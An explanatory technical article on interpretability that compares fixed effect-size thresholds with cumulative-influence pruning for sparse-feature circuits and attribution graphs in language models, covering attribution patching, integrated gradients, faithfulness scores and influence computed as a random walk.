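# Fixed effect thresholds and cumulative-influence pruning in sparse-feature circuits

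## Why graphs of sparse features need pruning

A sparse-feature circuit is a graph that describes how a language model arrives at a particular output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that people can often interpret, and its edges are the effects of one feature on another. The full graph for even a short text is too large to read, so researchers prune it by scoring the nodes and edges and deleting those that score low. One rule deletes every node or edge whose effect is below a fixed threshold. Another keeps the top-ranked nodes or edges that together account for a set share of the influence on the output.

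### Features and the networks that find them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass, and the intermediate vectors are called the model's activations.

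Individual neurons make poor circuit nodes because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Sparse dictionary learning works around this by training a second network to re-express an activation in terms of a much larger set of directions, called features. Only a few features are active on any one input.

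Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this purpose. An SAE takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is what the features fail to reconstruct. Training penalises the size of ε and the total activity of the features, so nearly all the f values are zero on a given input. Marks and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. To find out what a feature stands for, people read the texts on which it is most active and look at the output tokens it promotes. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for finding circuits, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025)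 show a feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural noun subjects.

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder also models the computation, using sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For instance, the predicted MLP output at layer 5 is the sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 5.

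A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 consisting entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders, while the CLT reduced the whole chain to features in layer 1. But if the original model passes through a series of mutually reinforcing steps, the CLT graph does not show them.

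Neurons may also work as nodes in place of learned features, but the graph would still need pruning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traced circuits on the neurons directly. This seems at odds with the experiments of Marks and colleagues, whose neuron circuits needed many more nodes than their feature circuits to explain the same behaviour.

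### Nodes, edges and errors

To turn a forward pass into a graph, Marks and colleagues replace the original activation with the SAE's sum. Because the sum includes ε, it equals the activation exactly, and the model's output does not change. Each feature's activation is now a separate variable in the computation, with its own node at each token position. One feature still affects another through the model's original nonlinear functions, so the edge weights are gradient-based estimates.

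For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace each MLP's output with the CLT's output plus a constant that corrects the reconstruction error. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The attention patterns determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, and the model uses the denominators to rescale its activations. With these changes, every connection between two features is linear. The weight of an edge is then the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, and the weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation function applies. The attribution graph has nodes for features, input tokens, errors and output logits.

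Freezing attention makes the edges exact, but the graph then doesn't show why attention moved a piece of information. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the most important step, the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

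No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the activation variance. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Both groups keep the unreconstructed part in the graph as error nodes, which have measurable effects but can't be interpreted. In a sparse feature circuit, edges can run into and out of an error node, but in an attribution graph error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

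When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal features originated. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they block the tracing of important circuits. Their report is a section of a multi-laboratory review of attribution graphs introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

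### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers test how much a node matters through ablation, overwriting its value during a forward pass and observing what changes. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the node's average over a dataset. Patching, a related intervention, inserts the node's value from a different input. For example, Marks and colleagues run the model on "The teacher", insert a node's value from "The teachers", and measure how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" towards "are".

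The direct effect of one node on another is the part of the change that travels along the single edge between them, without passing through any other node. The indirect effect of a node is the change in the output when the node takes a different value and everything downstream responds, so it covers every path from the node to the output. Hanna and colleagues call this the total effect, and Ameisen and colleagues use "indirect" only for paths that pass through other features.

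A feature's direct and total effects on the output can differ greatly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it, and features for "accountant" are already active before the model outputs the article. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article in cases that call for "an". The drop was much smaller when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features so that only the direct effect could reach the output. The "accountant" features evidently work largely through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", so a pruning rule based only on direct edges to the output would undervalue them.

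### The size of the problem

Sparse dictionaries keep the number of nodes fairly low. In the largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, an average of 88 of 10 million features were active per token in an 18-layer research model, and 235 of 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of edges is a bigger problem. At the Haiku rate, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes. Edges can run only to later layers and to the same or later token positions, so there are roughly 1.5 million possible edges. Doubling the length of the prompt nearly quadruples that number.

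Circuit tracing also produces graphs on a similar scale in diffusion models that generate images. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a median of 10,356 nodes in its raw graphs for image targets. Merging each feature's appearances at different positions reduces the typical graph to between 900 and 1,000 nodes, but these graphs still have 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Larger graphs also fit poorly in memory, which is partly why Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt.

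An alternative would be to train the dictionary to use fewer features. In a test of this idea, described in the review that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, researchers took CLTs with varying numbers of active features, pruned their graphs to varying degrees, and compared the graphs' replacement scores, which measure the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. For a given final size, an unpruned graph from a very sparse CLT scored worse than a pruned graph from a less sparse one, although very heavily pruned graphs also scored badly. They estimate that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should keep. On that estimate, pruning removes 80 to 90% of the active features, so the choice of pruning rule strongly affects what the finished graph contains.

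### Two rules and the choices that accompany them

Marks and colleagues estimate the indirect effect of every node and edge on a chosen output measure, then delete those whose absolute effect falls below a fixed threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative-influence threshold. A node's influence is the summed strength of all paths from it to the output logits. They rank nodes by influence and keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. They then prune the remaining edges the same way, with the share set at 98%.

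Besides pruning, the two groups made other different choices that affect the graph, including which dictionary to use. Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer, so a single concept can appear as a separate node at each of these places. A CLT merges many such repetitions into one feature, so node counts from the two kinds of graph can't be compared directly.

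To explain a model's behaviour on a task, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over a dataset of examples, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. A feature with a large effect in one example out of a hundred, and none in the rest, keeps only a hundredth of that effect in the average and may fall below the threshold. In an attribution graph for that one example, the same feature could rank near the top. But attribution graphs are less general. The review describes them as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

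The features that appear in a graph also depend on the output measure. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use the difference in log-probability between two verb forms. For tasks without a natural pair of answers, they use the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues weight the logits of likely next tokens by their probabilities. The circuit-tracer library uses the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. A difference between two answers cancels out any feature that raises both equally, whereas a weighted sum of logits keeps it. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with "a" and "an", only a small part of the influence flowed through the planning features. They suggest that much of the rest came from features of this kind, which detect the need for an article and promote both forms.

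None of these choices determines the pruning rule. Hanna and Ameisen applied the 80% and 98% shares to graphs built from per-layer transcoders, and circuit-tracer can compute an attribution graph for a difference between logits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a fixed cut to a transcoder attribution graph, deleting edges whose absolute weight is below a small constant. That weight measures an edge's direct effect on the next node, not its effect on the output. *DifFRACT* applies a fixed cut while building the graph, then prunes it to the edges carrying 98% of the remaining influence. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used a different rule, keeping a fixed number of the strongest paths at each step of the search. Ameisen and colleagues later built on their method.

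A clean test of the two rules would apply both to the same graph, with the same dictionary, inputs and output measure. The main results of Marks and colleagues and of Ameisen and colleagues differ in all three, so a difference in their scores does not by itself show that one rule is better. A comparison has to separate the effect of pruning from the effects of the other choices as far as the published evidence allows.

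## Cutting at a fixed effect size

The fixed-threshold rule of Marks and colleagues has two settings, a node threshold T_N and an edge threshold T_E. Their meaning depends on how the effect scores are calculated.

### The effect of a single node

The calculation starts from the output measure, m. For the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers", m is log P("are") − log P("is"), the log-probability of the verb form that fits the patch input minus that of the form that fits the clean input. The two log-probabilities share a normalising term that cancels, so m is also the difference between the two logits.

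The indirect effect of a node a is

IE(m; a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" notation stands for patching, in which node a takes its value from the patch input while the model runs on the clean input. Suppose m is −2.0 on "The teacher" and rises to −1.5 after this replacement. The indirect effect is then 0.5, so patching this one node multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

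Many behaviours have no natural patch input. For these, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero and use the loss as the output measure m, so the effect becomes m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x). A positive effect then means that the model predicts the right answer less well without the node. They used this method for a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography, and for thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm found in a large text corpus.

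### Estimating every effect at once

Measuring each node's indirect effect directly takes a separate forward pass. Marks and colleagues placed SAEs at 19 points in Pythia-70M. By the averages they report, about 1,860 features are active on each token, or roughly 11,000 across a six-token sentence.

Attribution patching avoids this cost by using the gradient, which is the slope of m with respect to the node's value:

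ÎE(m; a) = (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes give the clean and patch values of every node, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. The estimate is exact when m is a straight-line function of a, but it can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose m stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit of a. Moving a from a clean value of 0 to a patch value of 3 raises m by 2. But the slope at the clean value is 0, so attribution patching scores the node 0, and any threshold would delete it.

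Integrated gradients takes the slope at several points between the two values and averages them:

ÎE(m; a) = (1/10) × Σ (∂m/∂a at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The sum runs over α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. In the example above, seven of the ten points lie where the slope is 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2. With more steps, the estimate converges on the exact indirect effect, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

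The extra accuracy of integrated gradients requires more computation. Changing an upstream node also changes the nodes downstream of it, so the method can't process both in the same pass. The added computation grows with the number of steps and the number of stages that must run in sequence. Marks and colleagues still used integrated gradients for their experiments because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

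Anyone who reuses one of their thresholds needs to know how the code scales this sum. The formula in the 2024 preprint by Marks and colleagues doesn't divide it by 10, but the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 does. A threshold of 0.1 on the average is equivalent to 1 on the undivided sum.

Gradients with respect to features also need an adjustment. The error ε is what remains after subtracting the SAE's sum from the original activation. If ε were recomputed when a feature's value changed, it would cancel the change, so the activation would stay the same and the feature's gradient would be zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat ε as a constant when they compute feature gradients. They also pass gradients to upstream nodes as if the SAE were not there, which keeps those gradients equal to the original model's.

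### Averaging before the cut

Marks and colleagues average each node's estimated effect over the dataset, then keep the node if the absolute value of that average exceeds T_N.

Marks and colleagues handle token positions differently depending on the data. The agreement sentences follow templates, so the third token plays the same role in every sentence. The same feature at the third and fifth positions is therefore treated as two nodes, each with its own average. In ordinary text, positions don't line up between examples, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all positions in each example before averaging over the examples. The feature then appears only once in the circuit.

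The rule takes the absolute value last, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. With a threshold of 0.1, it deletes a feature that raises m by 0.4 in half of the examples and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, because the average effect is 0. It keeps a feature that raises m by 0.12 in every example, even though that feature has a smaller effect on each one. In text without a template, effects can also cancel within a single example, when a feature raises m at one position and lowers it at another.

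The output measure for agreement always subtracts the form that fits the clean input from the form that fits the patch input. A feature that detects plural nouns therefore has a positive effect whether the pair goes from singular to plural or from plural to singular. If the measure were always plural minus singular, the two kinds of pair would give effects with opposite signs, and the most relevant features would have an average effect near zero in a balanced dataset.

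Some cancellation is useful. If a feature pushes the output in no consistent direction, it probably isn't part of a general mechanism for the task, and averaging its signed effects removes it. Averaging the absolute values would keep such features, along with any whose estimated effects are mostly noise. But signed averaging can also remove a feature whose effect depends systematically on context, such as one that promotes the right answer in questions and the wrong one in statements.

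Averaging can also merge several mechanisms into one graph. One of the automatically discovered behaviours was predicting "to" before an infinitive. Its circuit contains one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for words that take an object first, as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms influence the output through partly separate paths. A reader who thought the circuit showed the computation for a single sentence could assume that both run together.

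Because the cut uses absolute values, the circuit also keeps nodes that work against the correct answer. Marks and colleagues colour these nodes red in their diagrams and the helpful ones blue.

### Scoring and cutting edges

An edge connects an upstream node u to a downstream node d. Its score is the effect on m of changing u when the change can reach the output only through u's direct influence on d:

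ÎE(m; u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u with intermediate nodes held fixed) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The first factor is how strongly the output measure responds to d, the second is how strongly d responds directly to u, and the third is how far u moves between the two inputs. The product is a change in m, so T_E is in the same units as T_N. Marks and colleagues average the edge scores over the dataset, as they do for nodes, and keep the edges whose average exceeds T_E in absolute value.

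When both nodes lie in the residual stream, using the ordinary gradient ∂d/∂u as the second factor would count some effects twice. A feature in the residual stream at one layer can affect a feature at the next layer directly, because the residual stream carries information forward unchanged. It can also act through the attention block or the MLP in between. The ordinary gradient includes all of these routes, but the nodes in the attention block and the MLP have edges of their own.

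An edge could even pass the threshold where there is no direct connection. Suppose u affects d only through an MLP feature k. Each unit of u raises k by 0.5, and each unit of k raises d by 0.4, so ∂d/∂u is 0.2. If m rises by 0.1 per unit of d and u increases by 1, the edge from u to d scores 0.02, which passes a threshold of 0.01.

The preprint by Marks and colleagues removes the indirect routes by subtraction. For edges between neighbouring points in the residual stream, it replaces the second factor with

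∂d/∂u − Σ_k (∂d/∂k × ∂k/∂u)

where k runs over the intermediate nodes. In the example, this gives 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, and the false edge disappears. An edge between the residual stream and a neighbouring attention or MLP node needs no correction, since nothing lies between them.

This subtraction works for Pythia-70M because the attention block and the MLP in each layer read the same input and don't affect each other. In many other models, including Gemma-2-2B, the attention block feeds the MLP. A route from u through both blocks would then appear in the terms for both the attention node and the MLP node, so the formula would subtract it twice. The ICLR version by Marks and colleagues, which adds experiments on Gemma-2-2B, instead holds every intermediate node constant during the backward pass, which gives the direct slope without subtraction.

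Arora and colleagues tested whether blocking the intermediate routes improves neuron circuits. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement tasks and ranked the edges between them in several ways. Ranking by direct effect gave better circuits than ranking by total effect, which includes routes through other neurons. When ranked by direct effect, about a tenth of the candidate edges preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

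### How much of the behaviour survives

Marks and colleagues judge a circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average output measure for the full model. m(C) is the same measure after ablating every node outside the circuit, which means setting each one to its average value at that token position. m(∅) is the measure after ablating every node. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the model with every node ablated. Scores can exceed 1 because the ablation may remove nodes that work against the correct answer.

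Marks and colleagues also compute the faithfulness of the complement, which is everything except the circuit, and call this test completeness. If the circuit contains all the parts that matter, the complement should score 0.

They ran both tests on four agreement tasks, using sentence pairs that had played no part in finding the circuits:

| Task | Example input |
|---|---|
| Simple | The parents |
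| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars |

Features in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuits. The researchers therefore evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, which in Pythia-70M means layer 2 onwards. The scores do not measure whether the circuit has the right early features.

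They then varied T_N to produce circuits of different sizes. In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes (under 100 in the preprint) accounted for most of the model's performance, averaged over the four tasks. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 nodes to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were about 500 feature nodes and about 50,000 neurons.

The comparison with neurons is less clear than these numbers make it seem, because some nodes in the feature circuits are error nodes, each of which holds an entire vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach.

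Circuit size also depends on what counts as a neuron. The neurons in this comparison are single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built on MLP outputs. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The difference in definition accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the two groups' results on neurons. The figure of 1,500 reflects one definition, and others can give much smaller circuits.

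On the completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated Pythia-70M's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. With neurons, this took ablating hundreds of nodes in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. This shows that the top-ranked features are necessary for the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit includes everything that matters. If a computation is a chain of ten steps, removing one step stops it, so a circuit containing only that step would pass the test while leaving out the other nine.

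### The 86-node circuit

Marks and colleagues examined agreement across a relative clause more closely, labelling every node by hand. They set T_N to 0.1, which the preprint describes as relatively high, and obtained a circuit for Pythia-70M with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. That faithfulness is surprisingly low, given that about 100 nodes account for most of the performance in the other experiment.

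Neither version of the paper reconciles the numbers, but the ICLR version states that the researchers tuned the threshold to get a small circuit with faithfulness above 0.2, so that the number of nodes to label would stay manageable. The 0.21 therefore comes from a deliberately strict cut on one task, while the figure of about 100 nodes is an average over four tasks. Agreement across a relative clause is plausibly harder than average to capture, because the model has to carry the subject's grammatical number past another noun and a verb. The two counts may also cover different parts of the circuit, since the 86 nodes include embeddings and early layers, which the faithfulness test leaves out.

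There is less to explain for Gemma-2-2B. Its hand-labelled circuit, with 223 nodes, also scores 0.21, and a circuit of 500 nodes could well score much higher.

The distinction matters because the account of how the model works is based on the labelled circuit. In that account, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and one pathway connects them directly to features that promote matching verbs. A second pathway uses features that detect clause boundaries to move this information to the end of the clause. The labelled circuit reproduces about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. The remaining four fifths depend on nodes with smaller average effects, which may belong to the same two pathways or to something else.

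A small circuit can still be useful if it contains the features with the strongest effects. Marks and colleagues showed this with the profession classifier, which had learned to rely on gender after being trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. At T_N = 0.1, its circuit in Pythia-70M contained 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

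High-effect features also tended to be easier to understand. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the 30 features with the largest effects in the relative-clause task an average interpretability score of 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features. For the profession classifier, the top 30 scored 81.5. However, some features in Gemma-2-2B that can have large effects on the output are active almost only on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The researchers could not interpret these features and left them out of the manual labelling.

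### Why a threshold does not transfer

T_N is in the units of the output measure, so the same threshold means different things for different behaviours. For subject–verb agreement, a threshold of 0.1 keeps a node if its average effect on the difference between two logits is more than 0.1. A change of 0.1 in that difference changes the odds between the two verb forms by about 10%. For a behaviour measured by loss, the same threshold applies to the change in the log-probability of a single correct token.

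Effect sizes vary even when the measure is the same. Suppose that changing the subject from singular to plural shifts m by 2 in one model and by 8 in another. An effect of 0.1 is 5% of the total shift in the first model and just over 1% in the second. Effect sizes also depend on how positions are handled, since a sum over a long text can be much larger than the effect at any one position. They can also depend on whether a node is patched or zero-ablated, because the two methods move it by different amounts.

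Marks and colleagues set the thresholds for their published circuits by hand, aiming for a manageable number of nodes that still showed the full range of feature types:

| Behaviour | Model | T_N | T_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Simple agreement, and agreement within a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 0.2 | 0.02 |
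| Agreement across a relative clause | Gemma-2-2B | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| The other three agreement tasks | Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Classifying professions | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Continuing a numbered sequence | Pythia-70M | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" before an infinitive | Pythia-70M | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The node thresholds vary by a factor of almost seven. The highest and lowest are both from Gemma-2-2B, for two agreement tasks whose circuits share more than 85% of their features. Some of the variation depends on how large the researchers thought a readable graph should be. The edge threshold is about a tenth of the node threshold in every row but the last. This looks like a convention, though the paper gives no reason for it.

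An advantage of a fixed threshold is that, within a single task and model, whether a node passes depends only on its own effect, so adding or removing other candidate nodes does not change the result. A researcher can also decide in advance what size of effect counts as negligible, but this is practical only if the output measure has a scale on which such a judgement makes sense.

### Cuts set as a fraction of the target logit

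A threshold doesn't depend on units if it is a fraction of the quantity the circuit is meant to explain. Arora and colleagues used such a threshold in January 2026 when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their target is the sum of the five highest next-token logits, and they keep a neuron if its estimated contribution is at least 0.5% of that target.

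The fraction has a clear meaning because the contributions of all the residual-stream values at any one layer add up exactly to the logit. RelP, the method used to compute contributions, freezes the model's nonlinear parts at their values on the given prompt, so that each acts as a constant multiplier. It then multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the target in this simplified model, which takes only one backward pass. The MLPs in Llama still multiply two quantities that both depend on the same input, which would double the contribution at each pass through an MLP. RelP prevents this by halving the gradient at that point.

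The scores that Marks and colleagues use have no such total. Integrated gradients treats each node as a separate input, so the effects of different nodes need not add up to the change in the output. A score of 0.1 is therefore a meaningful effect size, but not a fraction of a total.

For the Dallas question, the cut at half a percent left 257 neurons. To make a readable diagram, Arora and colleagues then selected by hand 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including neurons related to Texas and neurons that promote saying "Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons manually, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

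Arora, Wu and colleagues (April 2026) automated that second step with *ADAG*, a pipeline that traces circuits, groups neurons with similar roles and uses language models to describe each group. It uses the same default cut of 0.005 of the top five logits. They applied it to state capitals, addition and a prompt that leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, and also ran it on Qwen3 32B.

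For the medical prompt, they sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The five they examined most closely contain 13 to 51 neurons each. Setting the smallest of these groups to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, so the cut had retained neurons with a strong influence on the model's behaviour. Zeroing this group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, which suggests that it disrupted more than the model's caution.

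Arora and colleagues also differ from Marks and colleagues by applying the cut to each prompt separately, before ADAG combines the results. Effects of opposite sign on different prompts therefore can't cancel before the cut, and a neuron that matters on only one prompt can still enter the circuit for that prompt.

Another difference is that the rule, as written, keeps only neurons whose contribution is above a positive threshold, while Marks and colleagues use the absolute value. The rule would therefore drop a neuron that lowers the sum of the five logits, however strong its effect. It can still keep a neuron that lowers the correct answer's logit if that neuron raises the other four by more in total. ADAG did find groups that suppress the correct answer, and setting one of them to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.

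The relative threshold selects the same neurons when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number, because each neuron's contribution and the threshold scale equally. But adding a constant to every logit changes the sum of the top five, and therefore the threshold, even though the model's probabilities stay the same. If the sum were close to zero, almost any positive contribution would pass. Using a fraction of the difference between two logits would prevent the added constant from changing the threshold, because the constant cancels, but almost any positive contribution would still pass if the two logits were nearly equal.

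A relative threshold also does not control how much of the target the circuit explains. Suppose 200 neurons in one layer each contribute 0.4% of the target. Together they account for 80% of it, but the rule deletes them all because each falls below the 0.5% threshold. On another prompt, four neurons might contribute 20% each, also totaling 80%, and the same threshold would keep all four.

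## Keeping a set share of influence on the output

Ameisen and colleagues fix the total share that the retained nodes must carry and let the cutoff for a single node vary. In the last example, an 80% share would keep all 200 neurons on the first prompt and only the four large ones on the second, provided the remaining contributions are smaller. However, their rule ranks nodes by influence, which is calculated from the edges of the attribution graph, rather than by contribution to a logit. The meaning of the 80% therefore depends on how the algorithm calculates influence.

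### From edge weights to influence

Edge weights can be negative, so the algorithm first takes the absolute value of every weight. It then divides the weights of the edges into each node by their sum. If w(s → t) is the weight of the edge from source s to target t, its scaled weight is

A(t, s) = |w(s → t)| / Σ_u |w(u → t)|

where u runs over all the nodes with an edge into t. The matrix A has a row for each target and a column for each source. For example, a feature with incoming edges of 3, −1 and 1 has scaled weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. The same three edges would then have scaled weights of 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and inhibition would play no part in the ranking.

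Scaled weights have no units, so multiplying every edge into a feature by ten leaves its row of A unchanged. A share of 80% is therefore at least well defined for any prompt or model, unlike a threshold such as T_N. But the scaling also removes information about size. If a logit's only inputs are two features that contribute equally, each gets a scaled weight of 0.5, whether it adds 0.05 or 5 to the logit.

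The strength of a path is the product of the scaled weights along it. If a token supplies half of a feature's input and that feature supplies a fifth of a logit's input, the path from the token to the logit has a strength of 0.1. Each entry of A² adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between a pair of nodes, each entry of A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

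B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges run only forwards through the model. If the longest path has K edges, then A^(K+1) is zero and

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + A^K) = I

The inverse of I − A is therefore the sum in the second bracket. This sum includes a zero-length path from each node to itself, and subtracting I removes those paths.

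B has a separate entry for every pair of nodes. To give each node a single score, the algorithm takes the rows of B that belong to logits and weights them by the probabilities p of the corresponding tokens:

influence(s) = Σ_t p(t) × B(t, s)

with t running over the logit nodes. In one of the case studies by Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. A feature whose paths to the "basketball" logit have a combined strength of 0.2 gets 0.13 from that logit, plus smaller amounts from any less likely tokens it affects.

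When Hanna and Ameisen computed edges into a logit, they measured the logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, so a node that raises every logit equally has no edge to any of them. This avoids a weakness of Arora and colleagues' relative threshold, which changes when the same constant is added to every logit.

### Influence as a random walk

The scaled weights into each feature or logit add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities in a random walk backward from the output. The walk starts at a logit, chosen in proportion to its token's probability. At each step, it moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to the scaled weight from that input. It stops when it reaches a token or an error node, since these have no inputs.

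B(t, s) is the probability that a walk starting at t visits s. The walk can't visit the same node twice, because each step moves further back in the model. A node's influence is the chance that a walk from the output passes through it. If the logits in the graph cover only 95% of the total probability, every score is 0.95 times this chance, which doesn't change the ranking or the shares.

The total influence of all nodes equals the average number of nodes a walk visits after leaving the logit, which is also its average number of steps. Keeping 80% of influence therefore keeps 80% of all visits, but the share of walks that stay entirely within the retained nodes can be lower. For example, if every walk took three steps and each step had an independent 20% chance of hitting a deleted node, only 51% of walks would avoid deleted nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as percentages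 of influence only "very roughly speaking".

Counting visits also gives long chains more weight in the total. In the per-layer transcoder graph with seven Copenhagen features in a row, a walk down the whole chain adds seven visits, while a CLT that represents the same information with one feature adds one. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from an input token to the output was 2.3 edges long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Keeping 80% of the influence therefore covers different amounts of repetition in the two graphs.

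The walk describes the graph, which is only a model of the language model's computation. Still, Ameisen and colleagues found in tests that a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edges to the output did.

### Cutting nodes, then edges

The first pruning step ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. The published pseudocode ranks features, tokens and error nodes together, so an influential error node can take up part of the 80% even though nobody can interpret it.

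The algorithm then deletes the other nodes and their edges, and recalculates A, B and every influence score on the smaller graph. This rescales each node's remaining inputs so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a feature received 50% of its input from one feature, 10% from another, and 40% from many weak sources that the first cut deleted. The scaled weights of the two remaining features rise from 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.83 and 0.17, so they appear to supply all of the input in the pruned graph.

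Each remaining edge gets a score that combines its scaled weight with the influence of the node it leads to:

edge score(s → t) = A(t, s) × influence(t)

The score of the edge from s to t is the chance that the random walk crosses it, since the walk has to reach t and then step back to s. An edge that supplies 90% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.001 scores 0.0009, while an edge that supplies 2% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.1 scores 0.002.

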